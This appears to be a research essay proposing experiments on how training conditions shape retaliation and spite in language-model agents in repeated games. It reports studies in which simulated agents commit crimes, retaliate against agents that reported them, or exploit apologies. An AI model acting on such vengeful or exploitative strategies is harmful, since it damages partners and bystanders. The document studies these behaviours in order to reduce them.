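A punishment norm that helps under one set of incentives can do harm when they change. *Internal vs. External* used an automated search to find rules for a public goods game, and the resulting rules told agents to contribute everything and to punish anyone who didn't. When the pot grew by half before the agents shared it, groups with these rules scored 0.47 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and harm, while groups that wrote their own rules scored 0.38. When the researchers instead made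 the pot shrink by a quarter, so that every contribution destroyed value, groups with the old rules scored 0.48 and groups that wrote their own scored 0.54. The researchers had fixed the old rules in advance, so the result shows that an outdated punishment norm can do damage, but not whether trained agents would keep following one.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Developers choose an agent's partners, the scoring and the length of every match, whereas a herder can't choose how easy his cattle are to steal. Developers can also assign these conditions at random, which would settle questions about cause that the studies of herding societies had to leave open.

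Developers can also inspect and retrain an agent. The excess homicide linked to Scots-Irish settlement took about twenty years to halve, whereas a company can retrain a model much faster. But the company will correct only the faults it notices, and a punishment that training never triggers may first appear after deployment.

The largest difference between people and language models is how inclined they are to punish at the start. Models learn from human writing, but they don't simply reproduce human behavior. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) compared models with people in a public goods game where players could punish or reward one another. People punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while no model punished more often than it rewarded. Llama-3.3-70B, one of the best models, still contributed slightly more than people did. A condition that makes people vengeful could therefore have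 a weaker effect on a model, or none.

### Six hypotheses

Each hypothesis compares agents that are equally hard to exploit and predicts how far their retaliation will exceed the minimum deterrent. "Partly published" means that other researchers have described the effect in simple models or in people, but the prediction about trained language models is proposed here.

| Condition in training | Predicted retaliation | Result that would refute the prediction | Origin |
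|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, and partners that defect once and then repent | Milder | Retaliation is as severe as without them | Partly published |
| A platform that prevents or punishes offences | Milder | Agents trained without a platform are no harsher | Proposed here |
| The option of leaving for another partner | Milder | Agents that can leave do as much harm per offence | Partly published |
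| Explanations and costly apologies | Milder | Agents retaliate as much after a paid apology as after none | Partly published |
| Scores based on each agent's own points | Milder | Agents scored against their partners do no more needless harm | Published |
| A public record of retaliation | Harsher | Agents retaliate no more when later partners can see it | Partly published |

### Accidents and repentant partners

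One reason to train agents to retaliate less harshly is that some harmful moves are accidents. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) shows mathematically that unforgiving strategies do badly when players sometimes make mistakes. However, *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that defectors can exploit forgiveness when cooperation brings little benefit.

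Accidents may not be enough, since neither of two grim-trigger players gains by being the first to cooperate again. Training could solve this by including partners that defect once and then try to restore cooperation, but the design of these partners matters. The table gives an agent's total score against two kinds of partner over the ten rounds after the partner defects, in a longer match with the usual payoffs. One kind goes back to cooperating whatever the agent does. The other ignores the agent's first retaliation and after that copies the agent's last move.

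| Agent's response | Partner that always cooperates afterward | Partner that overlooks one retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Forgives at once | 30 | 30 |
| Retaliates for one round | 32 | 32 |
| Keeps retaliating | 50 | 18 |

An agent trained with a partner that cooperates unconditionally would learn to exploit anyone who apologizes. If the partner accepts only one retaliation, a short, definite response earns the most reward.

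More noise will not always make retaliation milder. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) simulated populations playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with accidents. Tit-for-tat did best when accidents were rare, but constant defection replaced it when they were common. The hypothesis therefore predicts milder retaliation only at moderate levels of noise, and researchers would need to test several levels.

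### Enforcement by a platform

If a platform already takes away part of an offender's gain, the victim needs less retaliation to deter the offense. An agent trained under those conditions should learn a milder response and may keep it in other settings, much as Canadian communities that had early policing were still less violent a century later.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested enforcement in a simulated town whose inhabitants, all running on Grok models, could steal, punch and burn down buildings. When software blocked such actions before they took effect, it stopped 341 of them over 18 runs, and no crimes occurred. Punishing crimes afterward worked less well. In one study, the typical gap between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was only an hour of game time. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them.

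Two of the researchers had designed the protocol behind the blocking software, though they registered their plans in advance and published every run. One agent, whose prompt encouraged crime, committed at least 86 percent of the crimes in that study. The models also weren't learning from rewards, so a punishment could affect them only as information. During training, a fine would lower the agent's reward and make the offence less likely.

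In another of their studies, the company running the town cheated and upheld none of the 42 complaints against its own agents. The other agents kept filing reports and did not retaliate, although people who can't rely on courts are thought to take revenge themselves. This suggests that removing enforcement after deployment may not be enough to make an agent vengeful. But the hypothesis concerns agents that learn to protect themselves without enforcement, and none of the agents in the town had trained under those conditions.

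Another weakness of enforcement that relies on reports is that offenders may retaliate if they can identify who reported them, as punished players did in public goods experiments. A fair test would therefore keep reports confidential or have the platform detect offences itself.

### Leaving instead of punishing

An agent that can find a better partner has less reason to reform a bad one. *Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) simulated populations with and without the option to leave a partner. The option raised cooperation by 42 percent on average across the settings tried.

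Leaving also helps offenders, who can defect on a new partner, leave before they are punished, and repeat this with the next one. Graser and colleagues explain that no population can be stable if everyone cooperates from the first round. The stable strategies defect at least once at the start and then cooperate with partners who stay. Agents in an AI marketplace might likewise treat every new partner badly at first, and a test that measured only retaliation would miss it.

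Leaving is a stronger deterrent when an offender must wait longer for a new partner. Suppose an agent earns 5 points for defecting on a new partner and 1 point for each round alone. If it defects on each new partner and then waits one round, it averages (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3 points, the same as a steady cooperator. With no wait it averages 5, and with a two-round wait it averages 2.3. A platform could therefore make leaving a sufficient deterrent by imposing a short delay, without anyone doing further harm.

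The payoff for being alone matters too. Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, found that the option to end a relationship helps cooperation when this payoff is neither too high nor too low. In *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020), where players meet only once, the option to leave did not help when anyone could meet anyone, but cooperation survived when players met only their neighbors and leaving wasn't too rewarding.

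Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found a case where revenge beat leaving. Their players could agree in advance to cooperate, and whoever broke the agreement had to pay compensation. The most successful players kept to the agreement until it broke and then usually defected for the rest of the match, much like grim trigger. But players who left earned nothing in the remaining rounds because they couldn't look for another partner. The hypothesis therefore requires that agents have other partners available as well as permission to leave.

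Evidence from people supports the same conclusion but is partly correlational. Arai, Tooby and Cosmides (2022), in *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection*, studied about 520 people in the United States and 520 in Japan. Those who believed that people around them could easily find new partners returned more money in a trust game and punished less. The researchers also varied a cue about switching partners. Participants noticed it, but their behavior followed their view of the society they lived in. If agents are similar, they may need the option to leave throughout training, and adding it at deployment may have little effect.

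Leaving a partner is a form of retaliation because it withdraws cooperation. An agent that leaves for good after one accident does little harm if the partner soon finds someone else, but as much harm as grim trigger if the partner never does. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, argue that people use distinct cognitive processes to decide whether to punish and whether to leave. Researchers should therefore measure both in agents, because an agent that rarely punishes might still leave after a minor provocation.

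### Apology, payment and guilt

An agent that learns a defection was accidental has no reason to punish it. Messages made neutral Gemma agents more than twice as likely to return to cooperation after mutual defection. But apologies can be insincere. *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, a review of evolutionary models of guilt, explains that apologies can stop a spiral of retaliation if apologizing requires a sacrifice or is impossible to fake.

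Suppose an offender in the usual prisoner's dilemma apologizes and gives the victim 3 points. The victim ends up with the 3 it would have had if both had cooperated, so it has nothing left to recover. The offender ends up with 2, less than the 3 it would have had by cooperating. If it gave only 1 point, it would still be 1 point ahead, so it could keep gaining by defecting and apologizing every round.

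Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues found a similar range in their simulations. Apology and forgiveness spread when the apology took more from the offender than cooperating would have, but less than the compensation for breaking the agreement. If the apology took less than that, players who planned to defect dominated, and if it took much more, revenge returned.

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested how current language models respond. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone, let each decide whether to apologize, showed each the other's decision, and asked each for one more move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologized could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers cases where one agent had exploited the other.

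| Model | Wronged partner cooperated after a free apology | Offenders that paid | Wronged partner cooperated after a paid apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 14 of 30 | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3% |

With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, every victim that received a payment cooperated, but with Mistral, 29 of 30 defected anyway. Claude's victims also cooperated less often after a payment, so a paid apology does not reliably end retaliation in models that haven't learned to recognize it.

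The payments may have been too small. In the standard version of the game, the offender gained 2 points and the victim lost 8, while average payments across all versions ranged from 3.5 to 5 points. But GPT-5.5's payments were only slightly larger than Claude's, so size is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The offenders also chose whether to pay, so the cases with payments may have differed in other ways. Assigning payments at random would show whether they cause forgiveness. Training agents in matches where a paid apology usually precedes cooperation would then show whether they can learn to accept one.

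In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) simulated guilt as a penalty that an agent imposes on itself after defecting, and compared six strategies. The most successful guilty agents defected at first, then gave up some points and switched to cooperating only if their partner had done nothing wrong or also showed guilt. Agents that showed guilt regardless of their partner's behavior died out when any agent could meet any other, because constant defectors exploited them. Some survived on networks, where similar agents formed clusters.

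The size of the penalty also matters. In ten-round matches where a cooperator gives up 1 point and its partner gains 2, the formulas in the paper imply that conditional guilt has the advantage when the penalty is between 1 and 9 points. Below 1, agents that accept the penalty and keep defecting do better, and above 9, constant defectors do better. If checking the partner for guilt takes half a point each round, the range narrows to between about 1.1 and 3.5.

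These simulations included no accidents, so they don't test whether guilt helps agents recover from mistakes. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock warns in Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* against drawing strong conclusions from a single simulation, and points out that a chatbot loses nothing by saying sorry. A developer who wanted the benefit of guilt would need a penalty that other agents could verify, such as losing a deposit held by the platform.

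### Scoring and public records

Absolute scoring, which the Center on Long-Term Risk recommends, is the most direct of the proposed changes. The clearest test is to offer agents, in a final round, the earlier choice of giving up 1 point to take 4 from a partner. Agents trained with absolute scoring, which counts only their own points, should decline, while agents trained on the difference between the two scores should accept.

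Public records would likely increase retaliation, because they let others see it. Some of the increase would be necessary for deterrence, so researchers would have to calculate the minimum retaliation needed to deter everyone who can see the records, and count only harm beyond that as excessive.

A public record could also make agents milder if partners can choose whom to deal with. Arai and colleagues review several experiments in which people avoided partners they had seen punish others. The prediction of harsher retaliation therefore applies to agents that can't choose their partners. The prediction also depends on what the record contains. If the record lists only whether an agent hit back, later partners can't tell a severe response from a mild one. If it also included the offence and the size of the response, they could avoid agents that overreact.

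### One experiment in detail

To test noise and enforcement together, a developer could train four groups of ten agents from one language model on repeated games. In two of the groups, 5 percent of moves would go wrong by accident. In one group with accidents and one without, a platform would catch half of all defections and fine the offender 2 points. All four groups would have the same games, exploitative partners and amount of training, and each agent would learn from its own points.

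Ten agents per group may be too few, because identical training can give very different results. In each of the splitting games used by Piche and colleagues, two of the eight runs failed. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also saw large variation between runs with the same rules.

The agents must be equally hard to exploit before anyone compares their retaliation. The developer could save a copy of each agent at regular intervals and use the earliest copy that loses at most 5 points in 100 rounds, whether to a constant defector or to a new agent trained to exploit it. These checks should run without accidents or fines, and before anyone looks at how the copies retaliate. If agents trained with the platform never reach this standard, they have learned to depend on the platform, and their mildness is not evidence for the hypothesis.

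In the main test, an agent and a scripted partner cooperate for ten rounds. The partner then defects once, goes back to cooperating, ignores one retaliation, and afterward copies the agent's last move for the rest of the 31-round match. This script avoids the unusually generous apology in the test by Yao and colleagues. If an agent won't cooperate for the first ten rounds, the experimenter can write a history of ten cooperative rounds into the prompt, as Ufeoshi and colleagues did.

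Each agent also plays a match in which the partner never defects, and the experimenter subtracts any defections there before measuring retaliation.

With a discount factor of 0.9, one round of retaliation takes about 1.4 times the 2-point minimum needed for deterrence. An agent that never cooperates again takes about 17.5 points, nearly nine times the minimum. The experimenter also counts the rounds before the agent resumes cooperating.

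The platform's expected fine is 1 point, so while the platform is running, the minimum the agent has to take from the offender falls to slightly more than 1 point. An agent that still retaliates for one round would then exceed the minimum by more than before, even though its behavior hadn't changed. The experimenter should therefore test all four groups both with and without the platform.

In the prisoner's dilemma, it is hard to tell an agent that matches the harm it suffered from one that aims only to deter, because they would retaliate by similar amounts, 3 and 2 points respectively. The game about dividing hats, books and balls is better for this, because an offence can do ten times as much harm as the offender gains, and the agent can vary the size of its response.

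The agent also plays a third party at the same time, which tests how it treats bystanders. If it cooperates less with that party after the forced defection than in the match without one, it is retaliating against someone who did nothing. Finally, the experimenter gives the agent unfamiliar tasks, such as dealing with a supplier who delivers late once, or submitting code to a maintainer who politely declines it.

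| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents trained with accidents do less harm in every test | Accidents taught a restraint that carries over |
| Agents trained with the platform do less harm only while it is running | They rely on the platform and have not become milder |
| All four groups do about as much harm as the original model | Habits from earlier training outweigh both conditions |
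| Agents do less harm to the offender but cooperate less with the bystander | Training moved the retaliation to someone else |

A fifth group, trained without exploitative partners, would show whether learning to resist exploitation makes retaliation harsher. The experimenter could also add the final-round test for vengefulness, using a punishment that lowers the agent's own score. Ordinary defection would not reveal vengefulness, because defecting in the last round earns more points even for an agent that isn't vengeful.

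### Interventions and the worse-deals objection

The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two kinds of change to training, and the first is to change what training rewards. Developers could score agents on their own performance, give them some reward for benefiting others, or search for situations that provoke conflict and penalize spiteful behavior in them. Such a search could uncover harsh punishments that ordinary training never triggers. Developers would need to be careful when rewarding agents for benefiting others, because the agents that Piche and colleagues rewarded for both players' points became easy to exploit.

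The other approach is to change the situations and examples that agents learn from. Developers could replace games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove games like Chicken, where a reputation for aggression makes others back down. They could also filter vengeful examples out of the data that agents imitate, and instruct demonstrators on how to handle conflict.

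Hsing and colleagues show that filtering is practical, but their approach could go too far. They removed examples with retaliatory reasoning and kept those that argued for cooperating whatever the opponent did. Their model became much more cooperative without getting noticeably worse at mathematics or programming. They measured cooperation, trade and survival, but not how much a determined defector could take from the agents. A developer who also wanted agents to resist exploitation would have to keep examples of limited retaliation that ends when the partner repents.

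The right time to intervene is uncertain. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers a case in which motives that form early in training become lasting goals, which would make an agent's first partners especially important. In another case, only the final training objective and the model's built-in tendencies matter, so developers should concentrate on what they reward. Researchers could compare these cases by introducing repentant partners early for some agents and late for others.

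The main objection is that other agents will offer a milder agent worse deals. Suppose two agents are dividing 10 points. One makes a single offer, and if the other refuses it, each gets 2. An agent that cares only about its own points will accept anything above 2. A spiteful agent that counts each point its rival loses as half a point gained for itself will refuse anything below 4. A rival who knows this will offer 4, so spite gains the agent almost 2 points.

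If the rival doesn't know the agent is spiteful and offers 3, the agent refuses and gets 2. Compared with accepting, refusing loses the agent 1 point and its rival 5. Spite therefore brings better deals only when others can recognize it, and otherwise it prevents deals that would have helped both sides.

The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that the harm from making an agent less spiteful is probably small, because rivals often won't respond to the change. They may not know enough about how the agent was trained, or may have already committed to a course of action. The group also expects its measures to matter most when alignment has failed, and it is less concerned about a misaligned agent getting worse deals. It considers the measures moderately more likely to help than to harm.

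The argument about missing information is strongest for private dealings between strangers. It is weaker where agents have public records, or where rivals can test many copies of the same model before making an offer. An agent can also bargain well without spite by following a published rule to refuse any offer below 4. A rival who knew the rule would make the same offer it would make to a spiteful agent. The agent would still lose some deals with rivals who don't know the rule, but the rule would give it no reason to harm them afterward.

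The group wants better tests for spite, and it wants researchers to show that the measures don't make agents much less competitive. Comparing agents that are equally hard to exploit would help with both.

### What simple games can show

The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that experiments with simple games can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Besides the problems of wording and test recognition, it notes that current models may not pursue goals very strategically. An agent might fail to retaliate only because it didn't notice the exploitation, and a developer could mistake this for restraint. Teo's near-zero correlation between punishment received and punishment given may be an example. More complicated games don't easily solve this, because they make it harder to separate an agent's willingness to cooperate from its general ability to reason.

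Before trusting a result, researchers can check whether it holds when they change details that shouldn't affect it. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes such a check for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The check keeps the payoffs fixed and varies how the prompt describes the agent's persona, explains the game and presents earlier rounds. If the difference between agents trained with and without accidents disappeared when the prompt changed, it would not reliably predict how those agents would treat a late supplier.

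The foundation prefers to measure agents' properties separately, but it also considers simulations useful for testing whether agents with known properties behave as predicted. The proposed experiment would use simulations for that purpose.

It also cautions that today's models behave as they do mainly because they were trained to be helpful and harmless, so their behavior may reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes. Tests that find mild behavior today would therefore need repeating as developers make agents harder to exploit and better at pursuing goals.
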